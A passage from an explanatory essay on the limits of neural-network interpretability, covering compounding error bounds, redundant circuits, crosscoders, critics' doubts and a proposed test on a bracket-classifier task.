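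Depth makes this worse. Suppose each of 30 layers adds an error of 0.01. The total is at most 0.3 if no layer stretches earlier errors, but the bound rises to about 3,800 if every layer can stretch them by a factor of 1.5. Real errors usually don't grow this much, because at every layer they would all have to point in the direction that layer stretches most. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't.

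They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with typical-case ones. If the 30 errors pointed in independent random directions and no layer stretched them, their combined length would be about 0.055. Such estimates could make bounds on large models informative again. But they depend on assumptions about how errors combine, which could fail when the distribution shifts, especially if the new inputs are designed to fool the model.

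Studying one layer at a time is also a problem. Joshi and colleagues note that several circuits can produce the same behaviour. If a second circuit takes over when researchers remove the first, they may wrongly conclude that the first didn't matter. The two circuits may also respond differently to new inputs. Researchers can use crosscoders to study all layers together, but the poor reconstruction of late layers in the story-writing model suggests that current versions lose a lot of information.

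Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss the more general objection that the relationship between data, structure and generalization may be impossible to understand deeply enough. These critics would rather put the effort into policy and safeguards around deployed models. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite the SAE results against the extreme claim that nothing inside a network is understandable. They add that larger models might be easier to interpret, because extra capacity could let them find simpler solutions. But they concede that the level of understanding needed for safety may quite plausibly be out of reach.

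The reply refutes the extreme claim, though less decisively than it seems to. Readable latents also appear in SAEs trained on random networks, so readability alone is weak evidence of learned structure. The induction circuit and the bracket rules are better evidence, because researchers confirmed them by changing the networks or their training data. The hope about larger models is speculative. Gordon and colleagues' method detected fewer clusters in larger models, though that may reflect the difficulty of measuring them.

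Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also quote the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who wrote in 1926 that the inside of a star seems less accessible than any other place in the universe. Physicists were able to work out what happens there because a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, are enough to describe a huge number of particles. Neural networks might have similar summary quantities, and the learning coefficient is one candidate. But if a network's behaviour on new inputs depends on millions of unrelated details, the comparison with stars gives no reason for optimism.

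A theory would have to cover only the networks that training tends to produce. The bracket classifier would be a good place to try every step. There are finitely many strings up to a fixed length, so researchers could check every prediction exactly. They could change the training data and predict how many networks will learn to check nesting. They could then look for the features of each rule with several SAEs and use the results to prove a lower bound on accuracy for the strings left out of training. If this failed on a task with two short, known rules, there would be little reason to expect success with a language model. After a success, researchers would next have to handle a task whose possible rules nobody knows in advance.
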